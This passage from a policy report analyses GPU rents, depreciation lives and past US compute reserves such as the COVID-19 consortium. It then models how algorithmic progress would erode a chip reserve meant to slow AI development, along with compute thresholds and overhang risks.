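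Coding agents don't clearly support either side of this argument. Better algorithms helped make them possible, so algorithmic progress accounts for some of the demand they created. But that demand came from a new ability, whereas Jevons' mechanism requires a lower price for an existing one. SemiAnalysis describes demand for AI tools as relatively inelastic for now, because the tools return several times what they cost. If so, cheaper tokens alone would have reduced total spending in the short run, and the 2026 rise in rents came from new uses and tight supply.

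If lower prices reliably increase spending, the holder of a reserve could expect steady algorithmic progress to keep supporting the value of old chips. But rents could fall quickly if they depend on a series of new uses, either when new uses stop appearing or when supply catches up with demand. Either way, the rents of 2023 to 2026 rule out the simple claim that a threefold yearly gain in efficiency cuts a chip's market value to a third each year.

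### Accounting life, rental life and technical life

Cloud companies spread a chip's purchase cost over the period they expect it to stay useful, which is its accounting life. Its rental life ends when customers no longer pay enough to cover the cost of running it, and its technical life ends when it fails for good or can't run the software its operator needs. People who argue about "GPU lifespans" often mix up the three without noticing.

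Most of these companies use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount each year. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. The longer life raises the company's reported profit but doesn't change its cash position. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the useful lives that five companies give for servers, the category that includes AI chips.

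| Company | Server life | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for some servers | Raised from five to six in 2024; returned some to five in 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Raised most to 5.5 in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five in 2023 |

On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate of its servers' useful life, while Meta lengthened its own. Amazon cited the faster pace of development in AI. The change reduced Amazon's 2025 net income by $1.0 billion, while Meta's added $2.59 billion. Amazon had assumed a server life of three years before 2020 and six years in 2024, according to theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm.

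The investor Michael Burry calls such extensions a way of inflating profits. Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge* reports his argument that a depreciation period of five or six years is too long because Nvidia's product cycle lasts two to three years. Burry estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that software can keep old hardware productive for longer, as Rajgopal reports. DSHR's Blog (2025) calculates that depreciating the hardware over three years could take $780 billion off the combined market value of five companies.

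Chips keep earning rent after Nvidia launches their successors, so a product cycle is a poor measure of rental life. The A100 is six years old and still lists at $1.94 an hour. It costs about 23 cents an hour to run, using the power and space costs assumed in the previous section. Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs finding that A100 and H100 rents imply lives of five to six years. But it adds that today's training chips may lose value faster because Nvidia now releases a better generation every year. The B200 is too new to show whether they will.

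Rents so far cast doubt on the argument in *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), that H100s would become uneconomic "at any rental price" once Blackwell was widely available and power was short. An H100 draws about 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000, so at Sarı's November prices a kilowatt of chip power earns $5.60 an hour with H100s and $7.99 with B200s. Switching to B200s would therefore bring in about $21,000 more a year per kilowatt. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) derives a B200 price of $75,000 from a quotation for a complete system, so the switch would take over three and a half years to pay for itself even if the chips were never idle. *AI Chip Lifespans* has held up better on resale. A used chip is of little value to a buyer without power, cooling and staff, so a reserve that plans to sell its old chips may find few buyers.

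High rents don't prove that the original purchase was a good one, as Rajgopal points out. Brightman, as reported in Fortune (2026), counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and the return its investors require. A $40,000 chip that runs continuously must earn $1.52 an hour to recover its price in three years, or 76 cents to recover it in six. At the October 2025 midpoint rent of $1.70, an H100 that lasted only three years would have left 18 cents an hour for electricity, space, staff and finance, which is too little. At the March 2026 midpoint, it would have left 83 cents. So within six months rents went from supporting Burry's side of the dispute to supporting Nadella's, and they could shift back.

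Revenue and depreciation are also close for the industry as a whole. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* cites an estimate that AI compute outside China earned $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation, which left $4 billion to cover all other costs.

Chips can remain usable for much longer than their accounting life. *DumpsterCluster* describes serving a 70-billion-parameter language model on discarded GPUs that cost about $60 each. V100s are nearly ten years old and can still run some medium-sized models. A reserve for a fixed task could keep such chips long after their book value reaches zero, provided its operator tests them and has the space.

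### What commercial prices leave out

Rent measures what the marginal customer will pay for an hour of compute in normal times. For a reserve, it is mostly a cost, because idle chips forgo it. A government that kept 1,000 H100s idle would have given up about $15 million a year in rent at October 2025 prices and about $21 million at March 2026 prices. Keeping the chips in reserve became 38% more expensive, although they could model a hurricane just as well in either month.

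These prices hardly reflect the benefit of having chips during a hurricane, because a customer who rents a chip to generate advertising videos doesn't factor a flooded town's needs into its bid. Emergencies also tend to increase many users' needs at once, which prices from an ordinary week can't reflect.

When capacity runs out, buyers may be unable to rent chips even at above-market rates. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that a customer in September 2026 offered up to 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for three months and found no supplier, although the offer was 15% above the highest rent in the regional index later that month. In the United States, The Information reported in April that Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting GPUs to their own teams and their largest customers, which left smaller firms short. A public agency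 that rents chips for three weeks every few years would probably be treated like the smaller firms.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports Silicon Data's finding that long contracts aren't always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies will pay more than the current rate to secure chips for later. That premium is the closest market price for assured access, but it reflects the losses a company expects if its product stalls. An agency would have to estimate its own premium from the harm a shortage would cause in an emergency.

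## Case records of compute reserves and shortages since 2020

An agency that wants to estimate the harm from a compute shortage has few real cases to study. The best documented is the coronavirus pandemic, when a consortium gave researchers time on some of the world's largest computers. Since then, the US record consists of a plan for a permanent reserve, an AI installation at a weapons laboratory, a chip shortage at the intelligence agencies and a company's planned gift of computing credits. Most of these efforts also lacked something besides chips, such as legal authority, secure buildings or data.

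### The COVID-19 consortium

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium formed in March 2020 to give researchers studying the virus access to supercomputers and cloud servers. Its main US government participants were the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NASA, according to *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024). Companies, universities and non-profit organisations also joined.

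The consortium had a working procedure within a week, partly because the NSF already had tools for receiving and reviewing research proposals. By October 2021 it had 43 members from many countries, and the National Science and Technology Council put their combined computing power at over 600 petaflops.

Researchers applied through one website instead of approaching each computing centre. Reviewers assessed each proposal, the consortium matched it to a suitable machine, and staff helped the researchers get started. For example, a team simulating how drugs bind to a viral protein might need a large GPU cluster, while a team forecasting hospital admissions could use ordinary cloud servers. The consortium reviewed over 180 proposals, and more than 100 became projects.

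Those projects studied the structure of the virus and how it spreads, searched for treatments and vaccines, and planned deliveries of medical supplies. Cohen and Patel also mention simulations of air flow and models of hospital use. The drug research was at an early stage and took place mainly in universities. The council doesn't estimate how much the computers sped up any treatment or hospital plan, so planners can't use its figures to work out the value of a petaflop.

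The consortium had no formal partnership agreements, so it was limited to open research that users could publish. A company that wanted to keep a promising compound secret could not use it for that work. The council thinks a simple agreement on intellectual property would have made the consortium more useful for private work on treatments and patient care. It also thinks the consortium should have worked earlier with the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and FEMA, the federal disaster agency.

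The members' machines already had users, so pandemic research delayed other science and engineering projects. The council doesn't name those projects or say how long they waited, but it worries about the effect on long-term competitiveness and notes the extra work for the computing centres' staff. The consortium's cost looks low in a budget because it relied on machines that its members already owned, but the budget leaves out whatever the delayed projects would have produced.

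It is less clear whether the pandemic researchers themselves ran short of compute. Participants in the later exercise recalled that the consortium wound down gradually as applications declined, which suggests it had spare machine time by the end. Machine time may have been much scarcer in spring 2020.

### 600 petaflops in current chips

A petaflop is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. The council doesn't say which number format its total uses, but supercomputer centres usually rate their machines in double precision (FP64). The table shows how many current chips would reach 600 petaflops at the peak rates given earlier, first assuming the total is in FP64 and then under two other assumptions.

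| Number format | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 15,000 | about 460,000 | about 18,200 |
| BF16 | 240 | 240 | 150 |
| FP4 | 60 | 40 | about 17 |

Two racks, each with 72 Rubin chips, provide 576 petaflops in BF16, which is close to the consortium's total. In FP64, they provide less than 1% of that total. A pandemic planner would need the FP64 figure for simulations that require double precision, and a lower-precision figure, such as BF16, for running an AI model that proposes drug compounds.

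No single project could have used all of this capacity either, because it was spread over many separate machines. If 100 projects had run at once and shared it equally, each would have had 6 petaflops, or the FP64 capacity of 150 GB200s. At the August 2026 rent of roughly $5.65 per B200-hour, that would cost about $610,000 a month per project, or about $61 million a month for all 100. Actual shares were probably smaller, since the members' machines also served other users.

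### The blueprint for a permanent reserve

In December 2020, the White House science office asked for ideas for a permanent reserve and received seven responses. They came from the consortium's executive committee, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a national laboratory, a university, a small company and an individual researcher. The council published its blueprint for the National Strategic Computing Reserve in October 2021.

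Under the plan, a program office would run the reserve and write criteria for activating it in foreseeable crises and shutting it down afterwards. A separate federal body would approve each activation. If a crisis didn't fit the criteria, the office could still ask that body to act. The blueprint itself sets no threshold, such as a number of deaths or a level of damage.

The office would hold at least one exercise a year. Staff from the computing centres would practise with the people who would need the machines, such as epidemiologists and hurricane modellers, and test the software that connects them. Without this practice, a forecaster might have to learn to use an unfamiliar supercomputer during a storm.

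The blueprint estimates that the office would cost $2 million a year and a software platform linking the members' machines another $2 million. Together these are about 0.05% of the $7.8 billion requested for federal research on networking and information technology, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026). Most of the money would go on extra computing capacity, which the blueprint puts at 20% of each agency's yearly spending on computing resources. The council bases this share on agencies' experience with similar arrangements but gives no data.

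Whether 20% would compensate an agency's regular users depends on how long emergencies last. Suppose an agency would have bought a machine with a capacity of 1 and, with the reserve's money, buys one with a capacity of 1.2. On ordinary days its users gain 0.2. If an emergency takes a share s of the machine, they have 1.2·(1 − s) left, which is 1.2s − 0.2 less than they would have had without the reserve. Over a year, the gains and losses balance when emergencies occupy this fraction of the time:

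f = 0.2 / (1.2·s)

If emergencies take 60% of the machine, users gain more computing time than they lose as long as the emergencies last less than about 101 days a year. If emergencies take all of it, the limit is 61 days. The extra capacity would make up for the time lost to a few hurricanes, but probably not to a pandemic like COVID-19, when the machines were needed from 2020 to 2022. The calculation also leaves out the harm from delays, which matters to a student whose funding ends in June.

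Since the 20% applies to each year's purchases, the reserve would get newer hardware whenever the agencies did. This avoids the main weakness of a one-time purchase, which is that the hardware ages. But the reserve would shrink if the agencies spent less on computing.

The responses to the White House also objected to the plan being voluntary. The blueprint describes incentives for providers to "opt in", but Hewlett Packard Enterprise argued that a provider shouldn't be able to withhold a machine that matches an identified need. The company also warned that a crisis could disable the reserve's own machines. For example, an earthquake reserve housed entirely in California could lose power on the day the state needed the machines.

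### An exercise, a workshop and a pilot office

IDA held its tabletop exercise on 21 August 2024, almost three years after the blueprint. If their efficiency tripled each year, AI algorithms would have become about 22 times as efficient over that period. The 20 experts who took part came mostly from government agencies and national laboratories. They discussed a large leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay, and then an eruption of Mount Rainier, first a week after the event and again six months after it. They ran no computations, because the aim was to find out what each agency could contribute and what would stop it.

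The biggest obstacle was legal authority. Cohen and Patel report that agencies can solve technical problems fairly quickly if they give them enough attention, while getting permission to share resources can take months. It may even require action by Congress or the president. The participants' notes give examples:

- NASA would need emergency authority to admit people who don't already use its systems.
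- NIH would need emergency authority to let people see certain restricted data.
- The Defense Department allows only its own users with security clearances to run work on its supercomputers.

A university virologist without a clearance would therefore have to ask a Defense Department user to run the model for her. A petaflop on that machine is less useful to her than one at an NSF centre, even if the hardware is identical.

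A one-day discussion among twenty people can't establish how much compute the country needs, and only six of them returned the advance questionnaire. But they know their own agencies' rules, so their finding on legal authority is fairly credible.

The participants couldn't agree on which emergencies should activate the reserve. FEMA had over a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, too many for the reserve to respond to them all, but waiting for another COVID-19 would leave it idle almost permanently. They also asked whether the reserve should support research or immediate operations. A study of how volcanic ash will affect the climate can take weeks, but a plan for evacuating a town is needed the same day. Because of such deadlines, operational work may need more chips even when the job is much smaller.

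In March 2025, researchers, officials and company staff met near Washington for the two-day DECIDE workshop (2025) on computing for emergency decisions. They concluded that there was a "clear need" for the reserve. This is weak evidence, since many of them came from organisations that might supply or operate it, including national laboratories, university supercomputing centres, Google, Microsoft and IBM.

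Their list of gaps is more informative. It includes scattered and often incompatible data, outdated models, and the need for software that can quickly find suitable machines for emergency users and set up their work. Yet data-sharing agreements were outside the workshop's scope, according to the SCI Institute's *DECIDE*, a University of Utah web page for the event. Three months earlier, Cohen and Patel reported that agreements between agencies might be harder to arrange than the technical connections.

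The workshop also considered reusing earlier or approximate solutions and updating them when new data arrive. For example, a flood agency could simulate thousands of possible storms during quiet months, then start from the closest match when a real storm approached. If this left only a fifth of the usual calculation, the agency's coverage ratio would rise fivefold without new chips. Unused computing time normally can't be saved for later, and this method partly gets around that limit, but only for emergencies that someone has roughly foreseen.

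The reserve still appears to be at the planning stage. Cohen and Patel described it as not yet operational in December 2024. As of February 2026, NITRD called the pilot office an initiative to "envision a pathway" to rapid access, and the office's web page listed two activities, the exercise and the workshop. The page listed members including the Defense Department, the Army, the Department of Energy, NIH and the NSF, but not FEMA, which would refer many of the emergencies to the reserve, or NASA, which had been one of the consortium's main government participants.

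### Venado

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, is the clearest example of having a machine ready before a new model arrived. In August 2025 the laboratory announced that it was running frontier AI models on Venado, one of its supercomputers. Lehane identifies the model as o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and argues that Los Alamos could use it securely for national security research because the laboratory already had the computing capacity.

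The argument is plausible, because a laboratory that began building a secure data centre when o3 came out would probably have finished after better models had replaced it. But Lehane's account comes from the company that supplied the model, and he gives no figures for Venado's users, the chips assigned to o3 or any research results. The case therefore shows that capacity built in advance can speed up access, but not how much that access was worth.

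Venado also belonged to a laboratory with an established secure site and staff who ran supercomputers every day. A government that had stored the same chips in a warehouse would have had to provide the site and staff later. The case is therefore stronger evidence for keeping machines in regular use than for holding an idle stock.

### The shortage at the intelligence agencies

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for chips for the intelligence agencies. The article, which the Philadelphia Inquirer republished, describes a shortage that kept the CIA, the National Security Agency and others from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. The agencies hadn't set aside enough money in earlier years for facilities that could run the latest chips.

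At the price of $75,000 per B200 used earlier, $9 billion would buy at most 120,000 chips, and fewer in practice because the request also covers power and cooling. Congress had not yet approved the money at the time of the report, and because the request is secret, outsiders may not learn promptly what Congress decides. The administration was also moving $800 million from other uses to obtain capacity sooner, enough for at most about 10,700 B200s at the same price.

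Money alone couldn't solve the problem quickly. Amazon Web Services runs most of the agencies' classified AI models in data centres that are physically separate from its commercial ones and have stricter security rules, and companies can't quickly convert an ordinary data centre to classified work. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on commercial chips in a crisis, because even if the country had hundreds of thousands of them, the NSA could be unable to use any of them to process secret documents.

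The agencies could move some work to unclassified networks, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets. An analyst who asks a commercial system about a particular harbour may reveal the agency's interest in it, even if every photograph is public.

Contracts also limited the NSA's access to AI models. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon didn't cover the NSA, so the agency would have needed a separate deal to use ChatGPT even if it had the right chips. The NSA could run Anthropic's Mythos on older chips, but the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain threat after a dispute over the terms of use. The White House chief of staff still authorised the NSA to continue using an advanced Anthropic model, and officials were finalising a classified contract that would bar the model's use on Americans' data.

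### OpenAI's letter to Congress

Lehane wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 26 May 2026, four days after the article appeared, and cited it as evidence of urgency. He argues that the government has underinvested in secure computing and that a one-time payment won't be enough. He says national security work requires compute that is "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control". He doesn't propose a sum, a number of chips or rules for using them, and leaves the design to Congress and the administration.

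A reserve's value over time depends most on its being "refreshable". If a government bought chips only once, the newest model could stop running on them, a problem the intelligence agencies already had with ChatGPT. A budget for regular replacement would address this, but Lehane doesn't say how often the chips should be replaced or who should pay for the secure buildings.

The proposal would particularly benefit OpenAI. Its newest models needed chips that the agencies lacked, while Anthropic's could run on chips they already had, so buying the newer chips would remove a disadvantage for OpenAI. The letter also promotes Daybreak, the company's cybersecurity programme, and its scheme for giving approved defenders access to its strongest models. Government officials independently described the shortage to reporters, so OpenAI's interests don't make it less real. But these interests are a reason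 to look for other evidence before accepting that an agency needs the newest chips rather than a model that works on its existing ones.

### National Compute's credits

Antena 3, citing Politico, reports that National Compute, a company that pools computing capacity from several providers, planned to donate $100 million in computing credits to the US government for the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up scientific discovery. Researchers can use the credits for computing but can't exchange them for cash. Two unnamed people disclosed the donation before the planned announcement, and the White House declined to comment.

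At $3 an hour, $100 million pays for about 33 million H100-hours, or about 3,800 H100s running for a year. That would cover about 69 jobs the size of the health ministry's (1,000 H100s for 20 days). The company also planned to give each public-sector user of its network a separate $100 credit, enough to rent one H100 for about 33 hours.

How much computing such a gift buys depends on rental prices. At the midpoint rent of October 2025, $100 million would have bought about 59 million H100-hours on one-year contracts. By March 2026 it would have bought about 43 million, a fall of 28%. Credits in dollars therefore buy less computing when chips become scarce, which is when an emergency user most needs it. Credits in chip-hours would avoid this but could tie the user to an ageing chip, while dollar credits can be spent on a newer one.

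The donation was meant for planned research, so it would become an emergency reserve only if the government could redirect it and providers had chips free to honor the vouchers at the time. National Compute's 750 megawatts would be ample in principle. If used entirely for Rubin chips, that power would support about 300,000 of them, with roughly 16 times the consortium's FP64 capacity, though other customers might already have booked most of it.

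### Which limits better algorithms would have eased

The time an emergency project takes can be split into the time to get access to a machine, T_a, and the time the calculation needs, T_c. If algorithms improve by a factor A, the total becomes

T = T_a + T_c / A

In a hypothetical project, getting access to computers takes 60 days and the calculation takes 20. A tenfold improvement in algorithms would reduce the total from 80 days to 62. Signing agreements in advance might cut access to 7 days, the time the consortium took to set up its procedure. The total would then be 27 days with the old algorithms and 9 with the improved ones. Better algorithms are therefore worth more to a reserve that has signed agreements in advance, because they cut a larger share of the total time.

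The table applies the same reasoning to the cases.

| What was scarce | Where | Effect of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time for regular users | Consortium | Shorter delays, unless pandemic researchers used the savings for bigger calculations |
| Recent chips at secure sites | Intelligence agencies | Helpful for work that a smaller model can do, much less so for matching a rival's best model |
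| Legal authority and agreements | Consortium and planned reserve | None directly |
| Security clearances | Planned reserve | None |
| Usable data | Consortium and planned reserve | Small |
| Staff time | Consortium | Small, since people still had to review proposals and train users |
| Affordable rented capacity | Genesis Mission | More work from each dollar of credit |

The size of the benefit to the consortium is uncertain. The threefold yearly gain comes from language models, and the physics codes used to simulate air flow may have improved much more slowly. If a simulation of a virus protein had needed half as many operations, the machine would have been free for other users sooner. But the researchers might instead have simulated the protein's behavior for a period twice as long, and the other users would have waited as long as before.

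The intelligence agencies would gain most on fixed tasks, such as finding intercepted messages that analysts have overlooked, a use of AI that officials value. If efficiency on new hardware tripled each year and the usable share were 0.3 to 1, the agencies' older chips could search 1.4 to 3 times as many messages each year as the year before. That might make part of the $9 billion purchase unnecessary if the volume of messages grew slowly. The efficiency gain would help much less with a competitive task such as defending networks.

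Better algorithms can also help people avoid a legal obstacle that they can't remove. A drug company that the consortium turned away because its research was secret might have needed 1,000 H100s for 20 days, costing about $1.4 million. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year for three years, 37 chips would do the same job for about $53,000. The company could then rent the chips and keep its results secret, instead of asking the government for compute.

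Faster progress can create more legal work for an agency that runs classified models, because improvements often come as new models. Each new model may need a security review and sometimes a contract with a different supplier.

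## Models of reserves that slow AI development or supply safety research

The consortium, the planned federal reserve and the intelligence agencies' purchases were meant to give users more computing capacity. A pace-control reserve would instead keep chips away from AI developers until officials thought it safe to release them. No government appears to have tried this, so the evidence consists of a proposal, some arithmetic and a few studies of how much compute AI research needs.

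### How a pace-control reserve would work

Sastry and colleagues describe a version in which one government or a group of governments buys most or all of the cutting-edge chips from the leading manufacturers. It pays the market price, and in the United States it could use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first. It then resells the chips, or keeps them and leases out cloud access, at whatever pace it considers safe. It can also refuse large sales to buyers it hasn't vetted.

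Capping the number of chips manufacturers may produce each year would be simpler, but it would discourage them from building factories. Because factories take years to finish, supply couldn't recover quickly if the government lifted the cap. The reserve avoids this problem because it pays for every chip, including those it withholds.

Officials might review the evidence every six months. In one example from Sastry and colleagues, officials conclude that AI is advancing somewhat too fast for society to adapt. Buyers then get only half of the compute they ordered over the past six months, and the reserve buys the other half and keeps it for at least six more months. Alternatively, officials might conclude that current compute is safe, even allowing for some improvement in algorithms and data, but that the next generation might not be. They could then tell developers which safety measures to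 improve before the next review.

Sastry and colleagues also describe the drawbacks. The reserve could give too much power to its member states or to the officials who run it, and society rarely lets policymakers set the pace of a whole technical field. Its purchases would probably raise chip prices, though such a large buyer might negotiate a discount. Governments would need a lot of capital at the start and could lose much of it as the chips aged, unless they earned enough by leasing them out.

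Sastry and colleagues attribute this last loss to hardware progress, not to algorithms. They acknowledge that the reserve would not affect existing chips and would affect algorithms only indirectly, but they don't calculate how much the reserve would weaken as algorithms improve on chips outside it.

### How quickly better algorithms offset the reserve

Suppose a policy cuts developers' compute to a fraction r of its former level, and algorithms improve by a factor g each year. Effective compute returns to its old level after

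t = ln(1/r) / ln g

years. If r is one half and g is 3, this takes about 7.6 months. At 6x a year it takes 4.6 months.

Withholding half of new orders is a much weaker policy than halving the compute in use. If the stock of chips would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, it would grow by 58% in six months. Withholding half of the new chips would reduce that growth to 29% and leave developers with 18% less compute than they would have had. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, it offsets an 18% cut in a little over two months.

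Developers also lose the growth they would otherwise have had, so the time needed to regain the old level isn't the same as the delay. The table shows how long they would take to reach ten times today's effective compute under several policies, with the same two growth rates. (Both rates are illustrative, and the table assumes that fewer chips don't slow the discovery of better algorithms.)

| Policy | Months to reach ten times today's effective compute | Delay in months |
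|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 13.7 | none |
| Withhold half of all new chips | 16.3 | 2.6 |
| Halve all compute, then let it grow as usual | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Withhold all new chips | 25.2 | 11.4 |

A reserve that withholds half of all new chips therefore delays the tenfold gain by about three months. Withholding all of them, a far more drastic policy, delays it by nearly a year, but developers still achieve the full gain through algorithms alone.

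### The danger of releasing the chips

After withholding every new chip for two years, the reserve would hold about five times as many chips as all developers combined. If the new methods ran in full on the reserve's chips, each chip could do nine times as much work as it could have at the start.

If officials then release all the reserved chips on one day, developers' effective compute jumps from 9 to 56 times its starting level, which is where it would have been without a reserve. The delay ends, and society has to absorb two years of growth in chip numbers at once. AI researchers call such unused capacity a compute overhang.

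The jump could be smaller in practice, because older chips may get only part of the gain from new methods. It could also be larger if some of the new algorithms work better at scale, as the Transformer did. With the scaling exponents measured earlier, a sixfold increase in compute would roughly double the advantage of such an algorithm.

A gradual release would be safer, as long as officials measure it in effective compute rather than chips. If releasing 10,000 chips a month was acceptable at the start, about 3,300 a month would provide the same effective compute after one year, and about 1,100 after two. But a reserve that buys more chips every year and releases fewer will keep growing. Leasing the chips is safer than selling them because the operator can end a lease if the release proves to be a mistake.

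If the operator leased out the stored chips for less risky AI projects, it would have to check what its customers were running as well as stop them from training large models. As Barnett points out in *The Closing Window*, models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone.

Other countries might not believe that the reserve was meant to slow AI down. Barnett warns that states expecting a global ban might stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored AI capability afterwards. From outside, a warehouse of withheld chips would look much like such a stockpile. If a country held back its own developers without an agreement, its rivals might also continue developing AI.

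### Falling compute thresholds

Governments could instead limit what developers do with their chips. The regime in *The Closing Window* would ban training runs above a set number of operations and move all large clusters into monitored data centres, but people could still run existing models. Barnett works at MIRI, which favours such restrictions, but his paper is mostly about how they could fail.

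As algorithms improve, developers can train a dangerous model with fewer operations, so governments have to keep lowering the threshold. If such a model takes 10²⁶ operations today and the law bans runs above 10²⁴, the hundredfold margin lasts 4.2 years when algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year. At 60x a year, the top of Barnett's range, it lasts about 13 months.

The 60x figure is probably too high here because it measures how fast developers catch up with models that already exist. Under a working ban, nobody would have trained the dangerous model, so developers could not learn from it. At 6x a year, the margin would last about two and a half years.

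The limit on unmonitored clusters also has to fall as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 GPUs and governments don't monitor clusters of up to 100. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a cluster of 100 will be enough for that run in 6.3 years, or about two years sooner if the developer is willing to train for ten times as long. Developers could also link many small clusters over the internet, a method that AI companies are working on. If a single consumer GPU became enough to train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably be unworkable.

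He rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and concludes that governments would have to restrict some AI research for a slowdown to last more than a few months. Inspectors might regularly interview researchers about their work. This would be hard to enforce if the researchers moved to a country that refused inspections, and would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

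### Whether fewer chips also slow discovery

A pace-control reserve would last longer if withholding chips also slowed the invention of better algorithms. It might, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much they need. It lists 36 innovations used in training two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it uses the original paper to estimate the total operations used in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

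Many of the 36 methods had needed surprisingly little computation. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight GPUs, which would take between five and six days at full speed. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these, such as ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, still needed a lot of hardware for testing.

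Barnett then asked how many innovations researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. Limiting them to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting them to eight H100s. A reserve that withheld 90% of the world's new chips would still leave thousands of research groups with more than eight H100s.

But a cap that blocked half of the innovations might still have made little difference to progress, because the Transformer, which accounts for most of the reconstructed efficiency gain up to 2023, would easily have been allowed under both caps.

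The study has biases in both directions. It counts only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and most later work confirming that a method holds up at scale, so a real cap might block more than half. But researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different ideas. The list also excludes private methods and everything developers do after the main training run.

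Caps may matter more in future. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, still only a tenth to a hundredth of the operations developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested whether known innovations help small models. They trained language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, adding one method at a time. They compared how many steps each version needed to match the plain model.

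| Method | Gain on the smaller model | Gain on the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, plus a faster attention program | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

Sanderson and colleagues call the methods in the top three rows compute-independent and conclude that hardware limits can't prevent all progress. That conclusion seems right, since the methods helped even very small models. The term "compute-independent" is more doubtful, because the combined gain fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. The last two methods were harmful on the smaller model and about neutral on the larger one, so the evidence for their advantage at large scale comes from other studies. The experiment used two model sizes, which is too few to establish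 a trend for either group.

They also quote DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" for his company, rather than a lack of money. DeepSeek made large efficiency gains under those bans, but it evidently didn't regard better algorithms as a full replacement for chips.

A later test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives more support to a pace-control reserve. Gundlach and colleagues argue that growth in compute budgets, about 4.1-fold a year for notable models, may explain most of what other researchers measured as algorithmic progress. If so, withholding chips would also reduce the yearly gain from algorithms, because developers would no longer reach the scales at which the best methods become worthwhile.

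Their improvements that don't depend on scale come to 2.6x in total. Even if all of them arrived in the six years after 2017, they would amount to only 1.17x a year, and offsetting a halving of compute at that rate would take more than four years instead of 7.6 months. This estimate probably overstates the reserve's effect, because it leaves out better data, improvements made after the main training run and any new invention as important as the Transformer. But it suggests that 7.6 months could be too short.

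Researchers might also make up for missing chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the rate of algorithmic improvement as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of algorithms, K is research compute and L is researchers' labour. The constant θ sets the overall speed, φ captures whether ideas get easier or harder to find, and λ allows for duplicated effort. F combines compute and labour, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for lost chips with more researchers. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of compute to test their ideas.

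They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The basic version of the model gave 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. The other version measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run, and gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

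The data don't show which version is right. They include only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, so it weakens the second estimate in particular.

Even the second version doesn't clearly favour a reserve. It measures the size of experiments relative to the main training run. A laboratory that loses half its chips can then halve the size of both its training runs and its experiments, and still run as many experiments as before. Discovery slows only if the laboratory has to keep testing ideas at the old scale.

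Automated research would change this, because automated researchers run on chips. In the same model, the number of automated researchers is A·K_inf/c, where K_inf is the compute available for inference and c is the compute each one needs. Withholding chips would therefore reduce both the number of experiments and the number of researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute and inference compute as separate possible bottlenecks, and Tadepalli leaves a full account of compute's roles in AI research to future work.

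For now, it seems most plausible that a moderate chip shortage would do little to stop people from inventing better algorithms but would limit how much they gained from them. This would also make a sudden release of reserved chips more dangerous, because developers would already have a backlog of methods to use on larger machines.

### A fixed stock or a growing share for safety research

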